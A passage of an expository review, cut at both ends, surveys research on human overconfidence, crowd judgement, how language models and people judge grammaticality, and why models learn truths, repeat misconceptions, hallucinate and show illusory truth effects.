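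| Anna's impression of her chances | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that give her this impression | hard | hard, medium | all three | medium, easy | easy |
| Share she gets right | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

If Anna reports her impressions, she looks overconfident when she says 90 per cent and underconfident when she says 50 per cent, even though her impressions are right on average for each kind of question. Her errors don't cancel out when her answers are grouped by impression, because an impression of 90 per cent is always an overestimate. Erev and colleagues showed that the same real judgements could look overconfident when grouped by stated confidence and underconfident when grouped by the true probability.

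Now suppose Anna learns from experience and reports the figures in the bottom row instead, which makes her perfectly calibrated. She still can't tell exactly how hard each question is, so her average confidence is 65 per cent on the hard questions and 75 per cent on the easy ones. She is five points overconfident on the hard questions and five points underconfident on the easy ones. A perfectly calibrated person can therefore show the hard-easy effect.

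Two features of the experiments exaggerate the link between difficulty and overconfidence. Researchers often use the same answers to measure both, so if people are unlucky on a set of questions, the questions look harder and the people look more overconfident. The confidence scale also starts at 50 per cent, so someone who is purely guessing can only err by being too confident.

Random error in people's impressions probably doesn't explain all of their overconfidence about the drawings. If people had no idea where the drawings came from, and their impressions varied at random around 50 per cent, they would choose whichever answer seemed more likely and report a confidence above 50 per cent. For their average confidence to reach 68 per cent, the impressions would need a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, which is a lot of random error.

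Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed studies with two-answer questions in *Naive empiricism and dogmatism in confidence research*. The hard-easy effect nearly vanished when they corrected for the limits of the scale and for the use of the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Overconfidence also depended on how researchers chose the questions. For example, a person who knows little about two German cities might guess that the one with a famous football team is larger. This rule usually works, but quiz writers tend to pick exceptions. People who are reasonably confident in the rule will therefore look more overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions than on pairs of cities drawn at random.

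Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask*, used methods designed to separate bias from these statistical effects. They found little general overconfidence on two-answer questions. The bias that remained varied by topic and by person, but didn't increase with difficulty. The hard-easy effect therefore seems to be mostly a statistical artefact, at least for such questions.

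This matters less to somebody relying on another person's confidence. If Anna is right 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 90 per cent sure, a listener should discount her confidence, whether bias or random error causes the gap.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers had called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

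Overestimation tends to occur on hard tasks and overplacement on easy ones. Suppose everybody expects to get seven out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and everybody gets three. A participant notices that it went badly and guesses that she got four. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to seven, perhaps five. She therefore overestimates her own score but wrongly believes that she did worse than average. On a very easy quiz, people underestimate their scores but think they beat the others. Moore and Healy found this pattern in experiments with trivia quizzes. As with Anna's errors, imperfect information is enough to produce it, even if nobody wishes to feel superior.

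Americans tend to overestimate how well they judge news compared with other people. Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, asked people how their ability to recognise false headlines compared with other people's. Three in four ranked themselves too high, and on average people placed themselves 22 percentiles too high. Moore and Healy's theory would predict this if people find the task easy, but vanity would also explain it.

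Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, such as two dates for Mozart's birth. These ranges should contain the right answer nine times in ten, but in many studies they do so less than half the time. Klayman and colleagues found little overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when they estimated a number by giving a range.

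When somebody gives a single claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, overestimation and overprecision are hard to tell apart, because a person who is too sure of each answer also expects to get more answers right than they do.

### What many judges can do together

Averaging many people's judgements removes much of the random error. If each person is right 68 per cent of the time, as in Sultan and colleagues' data, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 25 people is right about 97 per cent of the time. When people judge whether strangers are lying, each is right 54 per cent of the time, and the same kind of vote would be right only about 66 per cent of the time.

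Real crowds do worse than this because people tend to make the same mistakes, but their judgements can still be useful. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary Americans with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

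This is a lower standard than it may seem, because the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, and their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6. But the crowd had done no research, and a platform can recruit a few dozen readers much faster than it can get an article professionally checked. Pfänder and Altay consider their results encouraging for the use of crowd ratings, since people rated true news as more accurate than false news in every country studied.

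A larger crowd doesn't help when most people share a misconception. If each person has a 40 per cent chance of being right about what a camel stores in its hump, a majority vote of 25 independent people will be correct about 15 per cent of the time.

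## How do people and models tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one?

English speakers as a whole can't be wrong about what sounds natural in English, because their agreement is the standard, though a crowd can be wrong about a fact, such as what a camel stores in its hump. Individual speakers can still disagree, and a sentence that sounds fine at first may turn out to be badly formed on a second reading. Models pose a different problem because they learn to predict text, and a well-formed sentence isn't always a likely one.

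### How people judge

A sentence can be more or less acceptable, whereas a number is simply odd or even. Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* how a 2017 study showed this. Lau, Clark and Lappin used software to translate sentences into other languages and back, which introduced mistakes, and asked people online to rate the results. Linguists use such ratings as evidence of whether a sentence is grammatical, meaning that the rules of the language allow it. The evidence is indirect, because people also mark sentences down for being implausible or hard to follow.

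Linguists have often relied on their own judgements instead of collecting ratings. To test these judgements, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida took a random sample of examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and had ordinary speakers rate them. The ratings agreed with most of the linguists' judgements. The sample covered 148 grammatical phenomena, according to Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), who reused the material in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*.

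Speakers don't always agree with linguists or with one another. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked 80 native speakers whether sentences were grammatically correct. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) re-examined those answers for *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. Participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" about 43 per cent of the time, although Dentella and colleagues had classed them as ungrammatical. Some participants rejected "themselves" as a singular pronoun, while others accepted it every time. Hu and colleagues attribute these differences to real variation in English rather than carelessness.

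Other mistakes do seem to come from the way people read. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many speakers, but it has no coherent meaning, because it starts by comparing numbers of people and "I" doesn't refer to a number. Readers also tend to overlook the missing verb in "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen", which needs a verb such as "won" after "hired". When people judged ten sentences with this kind of nesting, half of them ungrammatical, they were right 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

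Context also affects ratings. Lau and colleagues found in 2020 that when people read a passage before the sentence, they rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower, even if the passage was unrelated to the sentence. They attribute this to readers having less attention left for the sentence. A relevant passage also helps readers work out what a garbled sentence means, so it raises low ratings more than an irrelevant one does. In a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, which Lappin also reviews, pictures had hardly any such effect on people but moved models' ratings towards the middle. People may find a picture easier to ignore than a text, while a model processes both as part of the same context.

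### What string probability measures

A sentence can be improbable but grammatical, which makes it difficult to treat a model's more probable sentences as better English. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in 1957. Nobody was likely to say it, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, and they reject the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless".

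Rare words lower a sentence's probability, as length does, without making it worse English. Lau and colleagues corrected for both with a score called SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(its words taken separately)) ÷ number of words

In 2017, the corrected scores of the best model tested had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings. By 2020, newer models with a different correction for length reached 0.70 to 0.74.

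Meaning is harder to correct for. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a theory of how it affects string probability. A writer has a message in mind and either expresses it grammatically or makes an error. The probability of a string is then

P(string) = Σ P(string | message, g) × P(g | message) × P(message)

where g records whether there is an error, and the sum runs over every message and both values of g. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. They also assume that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. The formula then simplifies to:

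Grammatical string: P ≈ P(its message)

String with one error: P ≈ (ε ÷ K) × P(the messages one error away)

Here ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could make.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that begin with "The" or "A", continue with "moon" or "moons", and end with "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people write about one moon far more often than about several.

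To see how this can happen, suppose that people write about the moon 1,000 times as often as about several moons, that one sentence in 100 contains an error, and that five errors are equally likely. "The moon emerge" is then twice as probable as "The moons emerge" (1,000 × 0.01 ÷ 5 = 2). But it is about one five-hundredth as probable as "The moon emerges", which expresses the same message.

This is the argument for testing models with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in only one respect. If both express the same message, the message's probability cancels out when they are compared, and the sentence without the error should be more probable. A badly matched pair can mislead. "He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia.

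### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language.

The first prediction is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because they share a message, and that the correlation should weaken as the two sentences become less alike in meaning. Both parts held, but this is weak support for the theory, because two sentences of similar length that share most of their words would have correlated probabilities on almost any theory.

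The second, more demanding prediction is that the difference in people's ratings within a pair should match the difference in log probability. Ratings presumably depend on how plausible the message is and how badly the sentence expresses it, and plausibility cancels out within a pair. The differences did match in both languages, even though people had rated each sentence separately. The agreement should also have been weaker for loosely matched pairs. It was weaker in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese, perhaps because the Chinese pairs varied less in how closely they were matched.

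The third prediction is that string probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled English sentences and scored them in five ways, including SLOR. No method had an AUROC above 0.75, although the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of pairs. The word "may" makes the prediction hard to refute, but the result matters to critics of minimal pairs.

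### Is it fair to let a model compare?

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that minimal pairs replace a judgement of one sentence with a comparison between two. People can reject "The Danube flow into the Black Sea" without seeing a second sentence. In another paper that year, they argued that a model that needs a comparison already differs from people. They say that if string probability reflects grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

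Hu and colleagues answer that their theory gives no reason to expect such a threshold, because a well-formed sentence with an unlikely message can be less probable than a sentence that contains a mistake but has a common message. They add that a fair test has to suit whoever takes it.

A later experiment shows that meaning can affect a sentence's probability more than grammar does. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". They changed the ending to make it ungrammatical ("water cold"), odd but possible ("cold tears") or nonsensical ("cold laptops"), and measured how far each change lowered the sentence's probability in eight models. In all eight, nonsensical endings lowered it more than ungrammatical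 ones did. Odd endings lowered it about as much as ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth. If probability measured grammaticality, the ungrammatical endings should have lowered it most.

Leivada and colleagues conclude that string probability is not a reliable sign of grammaticality. But Hu and colleagues' theory can explain the same results. In their account, "cold laptops" correctly expresses a message that hardly anybody would want to convey, while "water cold" is a mistake in expressing a common one. Both sides therefore agree that a low probability doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence.

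Researchers still disagree about what success on minimal pairs shows. Leivada and colleagues compare using probability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical to inferring from a diner's disgust that a dish has too much salt, which works only if nothing else could be wrong with the dish. This is a good argument against judging a single sentence by its probability, but a weaker one against minimal pairs, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the feature being tested, so comparing their probabilities can show whether the model is sensitive to that feature.

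String probability isn't a reliable measure of plausibility either, which matters for later attempts to use it to score scientific claims. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. For example, models gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer". A brake can't write a parking ticket, but the word "brake" often appears near "car".

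### Looking for grammaticality inside the model

The linguist Roni Katzir makes a deeper objection, that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. Minimal pairs can't settle this, because holding the message constant doesn't show that the model itself separates the message from the grammar. People do seem to separate them. Speakers can recognise the common slip in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" as a mistake, however often they hear it.

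In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference between well-formed and bad sentences in the activations of six base models. They collected 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books, and made a damaged copy of nearly every one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deleting five words, for example, turned "Be a good lad; and I'll do for you" into "Good lad; I'll you". They then trained a probe to tell originals from damaged copies using the model's activations at the end of the sentence.

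The real test was whether the probe would recognise the subtler errors in three collections of English sentences that linguists use. The probe did better than string probability on all three. These are the approximate ranges across the six models:

| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, minimal pairs (share right) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, sentences pooled (AUROC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
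| CoLA, single sentences (AUROC) | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, sentences pooled (AUROC) | 0.51–0.54 | 0.57–0.69 |

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples, while string probability used none. But the probe did substantially worse than string probability on pairs of sentences that are both grammatical but differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". This result is more telling, because a probe that simply detected anything unusual should have done well on these pairs too.

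The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability, between 0.09 and 0.47. Adding string probability to the probe did not consistently improve it.

Wang and colleagues then tried the English-trained probe on sentences in six other languages, using four of the models. The probe matched or beat string probability on nearly every test. On Russian sentences, string probability did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.47, while the probe scored 0.58 to 0.65. The exception was Dutch minimal pairs, where string probability was right in 75 to 86 per cent of cases and the probe in 69 to 84 per cent.

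Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached similar conclusions with 25 models and a simpler probe. They averaged the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then used the direction from one average to the other to classify new sentences. After training on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, the probe clearly beat chance on 13 per cent of BLiMP's 67 types of error in the smallest model and on 94 per cent in the largest. On minimal pairs, string probability was up to 13 points more accurate than the probe in small models, but the probe was up to 7 points more accurate in large ones.

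Li and Kim also tested directly whether such probes just measure likelihood. They trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and highly probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on likelihood would have learned the wrong rule and failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. When they trained probes on sensible sentences and tested them on nonsensical ones, accuracy fell by only about one point on average.

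The signal for grammatical errors partly overlaps with meaning. Probes for one kind of grammatical error succeeded on other kinds 56 per cent of the time, and on 11 per cent of tests of other properties, such as plausibility and truth. When Li and Kim removed the part of the signal shared with those properties, the probes still worked almost as well.

The phrase "entirely foreign" is therefore too strong, at least for models with a billion or more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it when choosing words. Probes for truth have the same limitation.

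### Asking the model outright

Researchers can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as they would ask a person. Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models (davinci2, davinci3 and an early version of ChatGPT) about the 80 sentences from their human experiment, repeating each question ten times. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, but the models answered "yes" 75 per cent of the time. They were right 57 per cent of the time. For a typical sentence, about two of a model's ten answers differed from its usual one.

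Much of this was response bias. Davinci3 answered "yes" 89 per cent of the time and was right 56 per cent of the time, so it accepted about 95 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 84 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which indicates slight sensitivity to the difference.

In their 2024 retest, Hu and colleagues turned the sentences into minimal pairs and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences in each pair. The models made few or no mistakes on every phenomenon except the nested sentences that people also find hard. Hu and colleagues then repeated the question with the exact instructions that people had received, including which letter to answer with. Davinci3 lost its bias towards "yes" but stayed near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with Dentella and colleagues' classification more often than people did. Both the wording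 of the question and the age of the models had contributed to the apparent failure.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared the two methods in six models. They measured whether "Every child has studied" was more probable than "Every child have studied", and also asked the models whether each was a good sentence of English. Comparing probabilities nearly always did at least as well as asking. Showing both sentences in the question helped, but asking usually still did worse.

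Hu and Levy relate this to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows about the language) and performance (how well the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion). A tired person may misjudge a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Katzir argues that models' mistakes can't be explained this way, because extra time doesn't help models and their mistakes directly reflect their competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model may have learned a rule, as its string probabilities show, and still be unable to use it to answer a question. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" would be an extreme case.

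Newer models have largely overcome this problem. When Jang and colleagues asked models to rate sentences, ChatGPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. Two open models' ratings matched people's better than their string probabilities did, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.72 for InternVL3-8B and 0.84 against 0.79 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ratings of a third, llava-1.5, had a correlation of only 0.39, although its string probabilities matched people's ratings about as well as the other models' did. Lappin attributes this to its developers not having trained it to follow instructions. The faults in the test sentences came from machine translation and were probably cruder than the ones Dentella and colleagues chose.

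## Where does a language model's sense of truth come from?

A language model can learn English grammar from almost any page of its training text, because nearly every sentence follows the rules. Facts are harder to learn this way, because a particular fact may appear on only a few pages, some pages get it wrong, and the errors aren't labeled. Models still pick up a great deal of accurate knowledge just by learning to predict the next token.

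### Why prediction favours truth, and popular mistakes

A model's penalty for each token of its training text is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Suppose 100 texts name the capital of Argentina. Seventy name Buenos Aires, and the other 30 are split evenly between La Paz, Lima and Montevideo. A model that gives each city 25 per cent has an average penalty of 1.39. A model that gives Buenos Aires 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each has an average penalty of 0.94, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards the right answer, although nothing marks it as right. This works because the mistakes are scattered, as they were for the listener in the earlier example.

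True statements also agree with one another, so one fact can help a model predict many texts. The fact that the Danube flows into the Black Sea helps with texts about Romanian wetlands, river cruises from Vienna and the Roman frontier, while the false claim that it flows into the Baltic helps with hardly any. Because a model has a limited number of parameters, it should gain most from storing facts that are useful this widely.

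Training with the same penalty rewards a model for repeating popular mistakes. If 60 texts in 100 say that camels store water in their humps, a model that can't tell the texts apart does best to give "water" a probability of 60 per cent. A better model may learn to predict "fat" in zoology textbooks and "water" in cartoons. Its answer to a question about camels then depends on which kind of text the question resembles.

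Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested whether models repeat people's mistakes. They wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. People answered 94 per cent of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58 per cent truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most language tasks. Lin and colleagues said they would expect this if models learn false answers from their training text.

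The trend depended on how researchers asked the questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models no longer did worse on TruthfulQA if they could see the possible answers before choosing. This may be because lettered options make a question look like part of an exam, and published exam questions usually come with correct answers. Lin and colleagues had suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would do more to make them truthful than increasing their size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training does reduce common misconceptions.

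### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

A model that predicts text well should give sensible probabilities for the next token, but these may be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that the probabilities of T5, a strong question-answering model at the time, matched its accuracy poorly, though further training improved the match.

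Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, got better results from base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They labelled each possible answer with a letter and measured the probability the model gave each letter, so that it could not divide its probability between different wordings of one answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with size and when the prompt included example questions with answers. It got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

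For questions without answer options, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming. P(True) was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it separated them better in larger models. It was well calibrated only when the prompt included examples, and models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. It also helped to show the model several of its other attempts at the same question before asking about one of them, since most of the attempts must be wrong if they all disagree.

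Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Models trained this way on trivia could partly do the same for mathematics and code, but their probabilities there were poorly calibrated. The predicted chance of success rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document about the subject. To check whether the models had only learned which questions are hard for everybody, the researchers compared two equally capable models trained on different texts. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions reflected the model's own abilities at least a little.

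Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as a judgement about "accepted truth in the wider world". A model can therefore give a popular misconception a high P(True) and still be right about what people accept.

### Why models make up facts

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Some repeat mistakes in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would hallucinate even if that text contained no mistakes.

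Their proof links writing false statements to misjudging statements. They turn a model into a judge by having it sort a mixture of statements. Half of the mixture consists of valid statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half of errors chosen at random from all the plausible ones. If E is the number of plausible errors, the judge accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. The theorem is:

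errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes statements the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

For example, suppose the real text states the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those statements a probability of 1 per cent. It has not learned the other 20, so it spreads the remaining 20 per cent evenly over those people's 7,300 possible birthdays. Each of these statements gets a probability of 1 in 36,500, just below the threshold of 1 in 36,400. The judge therefore accepts the 80 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid half of the mixture, so the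 judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time. δ is zero because the 80 accepted statements make up 80 per cent of both the real text and the model's writing. The theorem implies that at least 19.7 per cent of the statements the model writes must be false. The actual figure is 19.9 per cent, since a guessed birthday is right once in 365 times.

The general proof covers both ways of misjudging a statement. When the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/E. The error makes up only 1/(2E) of the mixture, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. When the judge rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must still write rejected statements as often as they occur in real text. Rejected statements that are valid can make up at most V/E of the model's writing, so the other rejected statements it writes must be errors.

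The model in the example could avoid all errors by writing "I don't know" 20 per cent of the time. That phrase never appears in the real text, so δ would rise to 20 points and the theorem would no longer require any errors. Training works against this solution, because a model that gives the accepted statements too much probability as a group can lower its penalty by scaling all their probabilities down, and training usually finds such simple improvements. The theorem therefore applies to base models that predict text well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

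### Facts that appear only once

The number of errors a base model must make depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how many are missing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a text appear exactly once, about 20 per cent of further mentions will be of birthdays that are not in the text. A model cannot work these out from patterns, so Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and a model may remember a birthday perfectly after seeing it once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, proved an earlier version of this result that did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

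The exact result is less tidy. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, W is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with s at 20 per cent and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18 per cent with 100 million examples and 8 per cent with a million. With 10,000 examples the formula guarantees nothing. Real error rates may be much higher than these minimums.

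This explains why models rarely misspell a word or get a capital city wrong but often invent details about obscure people. Spelling follows patterns, and texts mention capitals often. Some mistakes have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads the name as a few tokens rather than letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

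### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up favouring models that guess.

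A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

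Thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. Some school exams already penalise wrong answers this way. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to do the same and to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers disagree.

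| | Share right, no penalty stated | Same, answering twice | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same, answering twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Answering twice reduced the share of right answers for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method. But it improved every model's score when there was a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer. The models were also badly overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so they would have done better by always saying "I don't know".

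### How much does this explain?

The theory does not define what makes a statement true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The 2025 version allows valid statements that are not in the source, but it still assumes that everything in the source is valid. It therefore can't precisely account for false statements in the source, such as those about camels' humps. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in the training text to raise error rates further, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

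Models often make up books and articles, but facts seen only once in training can't account for this, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors, journals and libraries mention most publications several times, so few should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are bad at storing lists of publications. Invented references don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum rate of hallucination.

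The argument about grading is plausible but has less evidence. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores on most tests, but this doesn't prove that the tests made models guess. The scores in their experiment imply that, when nobody mentioned a penalty, GPT-5 declined to answer about 7 per cent of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. Both developers compete on much the same leaderboards, so other choices in training must matter too. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users seldom say how sure a model should be before it answers, which weakens the proposed remedy. A model could learn to obey stated penalties and still guess in ordinary conversations.

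### Do models mistake repetition for truth?

People find a statement more believable when they have come across it before. For a language model, a statement can be repeated in the training text or within a single conversation, with possibly different effects. Repetition in training changes the model's parameters. This is useful when independent authors repeat a fact, but many copies of one false article can also teach the model the falsehood. Repetition in a conversation does not change the parameters, and it affects the answer only because the earlier text is still part of the model's input.

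In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether repeating a statement within a prompt makes a model rate it as more true. They considered training a model on the statements instead, but thought this would be more like testing people on facts they had learned at school. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and collected ratings from 1,000 people and from 1,000 participants simulated by the OpenAI model text-davinci-003. Each participant rated statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, and later rated some of them again. In both groups, earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth rating but not its other ratings. Earlier exposure had no effect if the participant had rated the statement for truth the first time.

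Newer models do not all behave like this. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play a social media user who reads five short news feeds. One statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for one of the same four qualities. The researchers used Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements with many different feeds, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table gives the average difference in rating between repeated and new statements.

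| | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, which suggests a general tendency to rate familiar statements higher. GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as no truer than new ones, and as less interesting. Llama rated them as slightly truer but lower on everything else, which fits neither explanation well.

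Even for Gemma, the effect is only partly specific to truth. Its cheerfulness ratings also rose, by 0.70, which was 0.28 less than the rise in its truth ratings. Gemma's truth ratings also rose much more for implausible statements than for plausible ones. The line Bouleimen and colleagues fitted to its ratings predicts that repetition will add 1.6 points to a claim rated 2 when new, but only 0.1 to a claim rated 6. In people, as described above, the effect seems to be largest for claims that about half of them accept.

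Processing fluency may have little to do with this. Writers seldom contradict themselves, so a model that predicts text well should favor continuations that treat a document's earlier statements as true. The role may matter too, since a model playing a social media user may rate claims as it predicts such a user would. Because the experiment compared statements the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen, it can't show whether the later repetitions added anything to the first exposure.

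The particular feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself did. All four models were small, and Bouleimen and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently. They cite a 2024 experiment in which repeated false information quickly made Llama-2-13b less accurate but had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They also cite a 2025 study in which GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion. But a discussion contains arguments as well as repetition, and a new argument may be a good reason for a model to change its answer.

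## Do models know more about truth inside than they state?

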